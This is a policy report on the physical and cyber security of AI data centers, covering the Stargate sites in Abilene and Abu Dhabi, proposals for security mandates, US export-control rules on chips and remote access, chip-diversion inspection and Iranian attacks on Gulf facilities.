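Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the case for government-grade security in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. While working at OpenAI, he had written an internal memo criticizing the company's security, and OpenAI later fired him, allegedly for leaking information. He expected AI far more capable than humans by the end of the decade. He wanted air-gapped data centers with guards and access controls like those of the most secure military bases, and thought companies could not manage this without the government. He also predicted that, without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and it is not clear from the public record whether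 he was right.

Harris and Harris propose specific measures. They want people with experience of sabotage operations to test the design of a new data center before construction starts, and intelligence agencies to help protect it against side-channel attacks. The NSA would test the laboratories' defenses and share what it knows about threats. The government would also support American production of critical parts, including a replacement for ASPEED's controllers. Because they don't think perfect security is possible, they want attacks to be traceable, so that the United States can credibly threaten to retaliate. They also want any national AI project to include offensive operations against rival projects, a proposal that goes well beyond data center security and, as they admit, risks escalation.

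IAPS drew on 21 experts and made four more modest proposals:

1. A security standard for AI data centers, which would start with current best practice and later reach the level needed against states. NIST would lead the work.
2. Public money for research into neglected defenses, such as protecting AI chips against side-channel attacks. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would get two new program managers for hardware and supply chains.
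3. Sharing of information about attacks and near misses between AI companies and governments. A federal incident-reporting rule for critical infrastructure could make some of this compulsory.
4. A survey of the parts that now come from China, followed by a move to more trusted suppliers. The Commerce Department could use its powers over foreign technology to discourage Chinese purchases.

Critical-infrastructure status does not itself impose binding security standards. Those come from separate laws, as they do for the power grid. The status can bring threat briefings and help in an emergency. US policy recognizes 16 critical sectors, and the ones for information technology and communications already include many of the companies that run data centers. Under the reporting rule that IAPS has in mind, the government would learn of a break-in at Abilene, but Oracle would not have to improve security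 there.

### What the government has adopted

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security AI data centers, in a section on military and intelligence use. It also proposed a center for sharing information about AI threats and called for working with developers to protect against hackers and disloyal employees. The plan directs federal agencies and does not bind a commercial site such as Abilene. That month, President Trump also revoked a Biden order that had attached security conditions to AI data centers on leased federal land.

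The defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 has more force. It directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys and write them into its contracts. The requirements can apply to companies that host AI as well as those that develop it. They would cover Abilene only if a defense contract involved AI at the site, and running the ordinary ChatGPT service there would not be enough.

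The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that OpenAI and five other companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so it is too early to know whether they will cover data centers. The six companies do not include Oracle, which runs the servers at Abilene, or Crusoe, which runs the buildings.

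California law comes closest to a binding security rule. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. This applies to OpenAI wherever it keeps such weights, including Abilene. But OpenAI chooses its own level of protection, and the law requires it to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

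NIST's draft analysis of AI data center security, which it discussed in July 2026, is a first step toward the kind of standard IAPS wants. None of these measures sets a security level that Abilene has to meet.

### The case against mandates

A security expert who works with the laboratories told Harris and Harris that reaching SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment", and that SL5 would almost certainly require entirely new buildings. Strict vetting would also shrink the pool of staff. A senior researcher at one leading laboratory said that well over half of frontier researchers were born abroad. IAPS notes that foreign states often breach even high-security government systems, so these measures would not guarantee success.

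Supporters answer that companies left alone will spend too little on security, because a theft also harms competitors and national security, and the companies don't pay for that damage. Harris and Harris add that security can't make the United States lose its lead if China can steal the models anyway. They also accept that losing the lead because of burdensome security would be just as bad as losing it to theft.

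Whether a security mandate is worthwhile depends on how likely theft is without it and how much delay it causes. Suppose that American developers are eight months ahead, that a theft would wipe out the lead, and that a mandate would delay them by two months and reduce the chance of theft to 10%. The expected lead with the mandate is 90% of six months, or 5.4 months. Without it, the expected lead is eight months multiplied by the chance of avoiding theft. The mandate is therefore worthwhile if the chance of theft without it is above about 33%. If the delay is four months, the threshold rises to 55%. Harris and Harris believe that theft is close to certain, so they would accept even a long delay. Someone who puts the chance at 20% would reject the mandate in both cases.

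The example overstates the value of mandates because a stolen model becomes outdated, and the country with more chips can still get more out of the same weights. But it also leaves out one benefit of mandates, since it covers only the lead and not what a thief might do with a dangerous model.

The cost also depends heavily on the measure. Blocking the cheap sabotage attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, a tiny fraction of the price of a $2 billion data center, and need not delay any research. Requiring SL5 at every Stargate site would mean rebuilding much of what the companies have already constructed.

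## The Gulf sites: agreements, export licences and the limits of inspection

The US government has had more direct control over the Stargate site in Abu Dhabi than over the one in Abilene. Advanced AI chips needed a US export licence to enter the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Commerce Department could attach security conditions to each licence. In July 2026 the department gave up that power over a list of approved companies, and in November it took back part of that power.

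### The campus and its owner

The presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled the project in May 2025. The Emirati AI company G42 was to lead a consortium of American partners on a 5-gigawatt campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

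The first 200 megawatts were due to start up in 2026, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). On October 26, the news site EconoTimes still described them as "expected" that year (*G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, 2026), so it is unclear whether any of the cluster was running by early December.

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42, the company leading the Abu Dhabi project. He is also behind MGX, the fund that owns part of the Stargate venture. The project's lead company is therefore controlled by a senior security official of the host state, whereas at Abilene OpenAI has to trust private companies with the building and the servers.

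Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain has its own data center plans, which are not part of Stargate. They are easy to confuse with Stargate because President Trump promoted both on the same Gulf trip, and the US government approved chips for G42 and Humain at the same time.

### How many chips the United States allows

Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reported for Reuters that the US and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement in 2025 for the UAE to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The export licences came slowly. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), the approvals of October 2025 covered only American companies such as Oracle and left out G42. Semafor valued those deals in the billions of dollars but did not report the number of chips.

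In November 2025, Commerce approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). The article says this is enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, so the figure seems to be 35,000 for each company. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would need about 70,000 chips and the full cluster about 350,000. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had reached G42.

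Commerce then replaced the licences with a list of approved recipients, in a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Since July 10, 2026, the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI and Oracle, have been able to receive advanced AI chips in the UAE without a licence. The rule does not limit how many chips they can import or set a security standard for the buildings that house the chips.

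The company receiving the chips and every end user must still be on the list. The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless Commerce acts, and the two must reapply if they have not become US companies by then. OpenAI's and Oracle's approvals have no expiry date.

Before the change, US officials who worried about G42's Chinese customers could object to each licence for the company. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that there would no longer be room for that debate.

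### G42's Chinese connections

G42 used to do business with Chinese companies and reportedly had ties to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecom equipment and AI chips. US intelligence agencies have also warned about the UAE's wider relationship with China. The fear is that former suppliers left back doors in the equipment, or that people G42 once dealt with still have connections inside the company.

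G42 cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. In October 2025, while G42 was lobbying for chips, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company's "gold-standard" measures would keep the chips from being diverted to China. By Semafor's account, G42 has built its UAE data centers using only hardware made in Western countries. The computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that a hacker can't get from one to the other. G42 screens customers, workers and visitors, and bars Chinese nationals from working at the sites. It also monitors activity in real time for jumps in computing that might mean a customer is training a dangerously large model.

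These measures are sensible, and separating the cooling system from the servers closes off one route for attackers. The claim about Western hardware probably covers servers and network equipment but not every electrical part, since Harris and Harris heard that some parts are made only in China. The ban on Chinese nationals is a crude safeguard because a Chinese intelligence service can pay a technician of any nationality.

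Semafor also mentions encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for the components that do the encrypting. A certificate under it wouldn't show whether the building that houses them is secure.

### Counting the racks

David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued in June 2025 that chip diversion is easy to police. He said the chips come in racks about eight feet tall that weigh around two tons, so an inspector can visit and check that they are still there.

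The arithmetic mostly supports him, provided that the inspector counts every rack. Suppose a site has imported 100,000 chips in racks of 72, or about 1,390 racks, and five racks are missing. If an inspector picks 100 racks at random from the import records and asks to see them, each missing rack has about a 7.2% chance of being picked. The chance of picking none of the five is roughly 0.928 to the fifth power, or 69%, so the check finds a gap about 31% of the time. The inspector would have to check about 625 racks to raise that to 95%. A full count always finds the gap and would take about 23 hours at one minute per rack.

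A full count against the import records would also expose racks that never arrived, although by then the chips might already be in China.

The weak point is that chips can be removed without taking the whole rack. In Nvidia's 72-chip design, each rack has 18 removable trays of four chips. Someone who took one tray from each of 90 racks would have 360 chips, as many as five full racks hold, but no rack would be missing. To catch that, an inspector would have to check the serial numbers in 25,000 trays. Older chips are even easier to move, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle.

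If a worker steals a tray, the site's own monitoring should show within minutes that four chips have gone offline. But Washington can't rely on that monitoring if the company running the site is diverting chips, so it needs an outside inspector to count them. Commerce has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, but the July rule sets no schedule for inspecting the data centers.

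Even a perfect count of the chips would only show where they are. It would not reveal whether a customer in Shanghai was using a rack in Abu Dhabi remotely, or whether someone had copied the model weights.

### Chinese customers who rent the chips

In the best-known recent case, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of smuggling Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026), an Associated Press report, said that Megaspeed also sells Chinese companies remote computing time on chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The case has no known connection to Stargate UAE, but Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, wrote that the trouble at Nvidia could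 also complicate the Abu Dhabi campus.

For years, renting computing time to a Chinese company was generally legal. Commerce concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud fell outside its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In the UAE, however, the conditions on individual chip licences limited Chinese remote access. Those limits ended when the approved companies stopped needing licences in July 2026, as Just Security pointed out at the time.

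Commerce closed much of the gap four months later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19. Data centers anywhere in the world now need a licence before using advanced American chips to supply "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have an ultimate parent there. Operators must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Those already serving such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

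The November rule also appears to bind G42 and OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, because Commerce put it in the part of the export regulations on prohibited uses and users, and the July approvals did not exempt anyone from that part. Just Security's objection was right in July, but the November rule has since addressed much of it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or a few racks of Blackwell chips, and a large training run would far exceed it. Linked data centers count together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's computing across several buildings.

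Identifying the real customer is difficult. The rule applies when a company has "knowledge" of the Chinese use, and a front company registered in Dubai or London might pass a check made in good faith. G42's monitoring could help because it covers what customers do with the chips as well as what they write on a form. But a customer can disguise a training job as several smaller ones.

At least 16 providers outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026). When a non-Chinese company runs a Chinese model, this may help Chinese developers compete, but it doesn't give them access to anyone else's chips or weights.

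### Weights under Emirati law, and the neighbors

Any model that OpenAI serves from Abu Dhabi will have its weights stored there. Brookings points out that a host government may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate. A state with those powers doesn't need to hack the data center to get the weights. It could also pressure local staff through their families and residence permits in the country.

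In its public security document for OpenAI for Countries, the program under which it builds data centers with foreign governments, OpenAI promises that nobody gets into its systems or models without its approval. That would rule out voluntarily handing weights to an Emirati agency, but it would not protect them against a court order or an armed officer in the server hall. To protect against those, OpenAI would need to keep the weights encrypted while they are in use, which the document does not specifically promise.

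OpenAI also promises to review the risks before each deployment of a new model, and accepts that some advanced models may be too risky for certain locations. This may be its most useful safeguard in the Gulf, because weights can't leak from Abu Dhabi if they are never sent there.

US export controls no longer provide a second safeguard for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule deleted that category, according to Morrison Foerster.

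Stargate UAE would take up a fifth of the planned campus, which leaves 4 gigawatts for other users. In colocation, several companies rent space for their servers in one data center, so one tenant's technicians may work a few meters from another's racks, and the tenants may share power and cooling. Separate buildings would remove much of that risk. The seven other American companies on Commerce's list are possible tenants, and a large cloud company would bring thousands of customers. G42 says it screens customers, but the public accounts don't explain how it would separate one tenant's staff from another's.

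### Who checks the safeguards

The promises differ a lot in how much outsiders can verify.

| Safeguard | What is public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's control of access and its reviews before deployment | A short document without technical detail | OpenAI; it names no outside checker |
| G42's screening, separation and monitoring | The account in Semafor | G42; Semafor names no auditor |
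| Security conditions on the 2025 chip licences | A general description | Commerce, while the licences applied |
| The July 2026 list of approved companies | The full rule | Commerce, with an officer in the UAE |
| The November 2026 limit on Chinese remote use | The full rule | Sellers and data centers check customers; Commerce enforces |

Commerce described the licence conditions as "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Just Security. These conditions were potentially the strongest safeguard, because a government could check compliance and withhold the next shipment if it was dissatisfied. The July rule removed them for approved companies. The two rules that outsiders can read in full cover who gets the chips and who uses them, and neither sets requirements for protecting model weights.

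### The Iranian attacks

The Gulf location also carries a risk of military attack. In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the drone strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September.

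In a video released in April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE, not the Texas site, as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops.

The UAE has been rethinking the project since then. Four people told Reuters the campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Officials are considering underground halls, and the redesign includes drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete. The first phase, which includes Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

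None of this is evidence that anyone has stolen chips or weights in the Gulf, and interceptors wouldn't prevent theft. Spreading the campus out might even make theft harder to prevent, because each site would have fewer neighbors but there would be more gates to guard, more staff to vet and more places to inspect.

### Whether to build in the Gulf

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centers anyway, and that the United States is safer if they use American technology under American influence. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips, and to invest in Stargate's American sites. OpenAI also presents its program as an alternative to AI from authoritarian countries. Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, reported that Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of Core42, has argued that the July change, which lets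 his company get its chips without a licence, will strengthen AI security.

Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, objected in May 2025 that nobody had made clear how the Emiratis and Saudis would keep the chips out of Chinese hands. The essay *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* opposes moving American AI to the region. Senator Elizabeth Warren alleged corruption in July 2026, saying that the royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Just Security criticized the bargain itself, finding that the UAE had apparently made no new security commitments in exchange for the July rule, beyond a reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

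The argument depends on whether China could replace the United States as a supplier. Bresnick and his colleagues write that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. If so, the UAE could not easily have replaced several hundred thousand Nvidia chips with Huawei's, and Washington could have asked for more. The threat of the UAE turning to China will become more credible as Chinese production grows, but even then it is a better argument for selling the chips than for selling them without security conditions. Commerce will have another chance to set terms when G42's approval comes up in April 2027.

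Brookings, whose project has funding from Google's charitable arm, does not rule out building abroad, but it wants the government to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and under what conditions. It helps to run a model close to its users, while training can happen almost anywhere. By that reasoning, OpenAI could serve Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and keep training and unreleased models in the United States. That would fit its stated principle of keeping the most advanced AI infrastructure in America, but its security document does not name any model or kind of work it would keep out of the UAE.
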